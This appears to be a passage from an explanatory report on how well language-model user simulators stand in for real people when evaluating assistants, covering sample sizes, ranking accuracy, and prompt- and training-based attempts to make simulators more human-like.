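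The sample can be small only if the gap between the assistants is large. If one assistant succeeds with 70% of people and another with 60%, the standard error of the difference, with n independent conversations per assistant, is

SE = √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / n)

With 180 conversations per assistant, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, so the 10-point gap is only just large enough to distinguish from chance. At nine or ten minutes per conversation, the study would take up to 60 hours of participants' time. The team would need about 350 conversations per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

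Just reaching the threshold for the 2.9-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1 would take about 2,300 conversations per assistant, or roughly 700 hours in total. Since no small study could show which of the two is better, the practical solution is to treat them as tied and use people to check the larger gaps.

Neither of the two main studies with people could test whether simulators rank assistants correctly, because the people in each study used only one assistant. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of GPT-5.2 as the assistant. The five simulators kept nearly the same order on the User-Sim Index, but the human data still came from conversations with GPT-5.2. The comparison of nine assistants above gives better evidence on rankings, and even the best simulator there reversed the order of about one pair in six.

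### Attempts to repair simulators

If a simulator fails these tests, the obvious remedy is to describe in its prompt how people behave. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried this with GPT-5 mini on 50 tau-bench tasks, prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Ordinary prompt | New prompt |
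|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error (points) | – | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

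The simulator's politeness and its timing of information moved closer to people's. It had already expressed uncertainty about as often as people did, but the instruction nearly doubled that rate. Instructions to show frustration made emotional words rarer. The calibration error is the most worrying figure, but it is uncertain. With the ordinary prompt it was 10 points on all 165 tasks and 18 on these 50, so a small sample can clearly change it a lot. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude only that prompting isn't straightforward, not that it can't work.

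Training models to imitate users or human conversation hasn't solved the problem either. In the same study, the four models trained this way scored between 46.9 and 67.2 on the index, compared with 76.0 for the best general-purpose model. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened the conversation as if it were the customer service agent.

These models are small, which could explain their low scores, but one comparison suggests that size isn't the whole reason. HumanLike-7B, a further trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, scored 59.8, compared with 69.5 for the original. The extra training barely changed how closely the model's communication style matched people's (35.2 before, 35.7 after), but its calibration error rose from 12.5 to 22.0 points. The training aimed at human-like conversation in general, so it may have weakened the model's ability to follow a customer's instructions.

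MIMESIS-9B, from October 2026, is a later model trained specifically to simulate users. It came last overall in the comparison of six simulators, although it matched real users well as a group. It received only a goal and the assistant's messages, while the profile-based simulators could also inspect the files the assistant produced. Lacking those files probably made it harder for MIMESIS-9B to judge whether the work was good.

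Giving simulators profiles of real users has worked best so far. According to Zhou, Sun and colleagues, SimulatorArena found that simulators with profiles agreed better with people's ratings of assistants, though not reliably enough for a profile alone to be enough. SimulatorArena's method also successfully ranked nine assistants, which is consistent with this finding.

A profile can also introduce errors. In one session that Zhou, Hsu and colleagues describe, the user wanted speech models that run on an ordinary processor, and the original assistant chose two. The profile listed those two models as the user's requirements, so a new assistant that chose equally good ones could seem to have failed. Similarly, if a user accepted a calendar assistant's suggestion of noon, a profile might list noon as a requirement.

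Developers also need to test any repair against human conversations they did not use to make it. A simulator trained on the test conversations could score well by copying those particular customers, without behaving any more like other people, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues kept their conversations with 451 people out of training.
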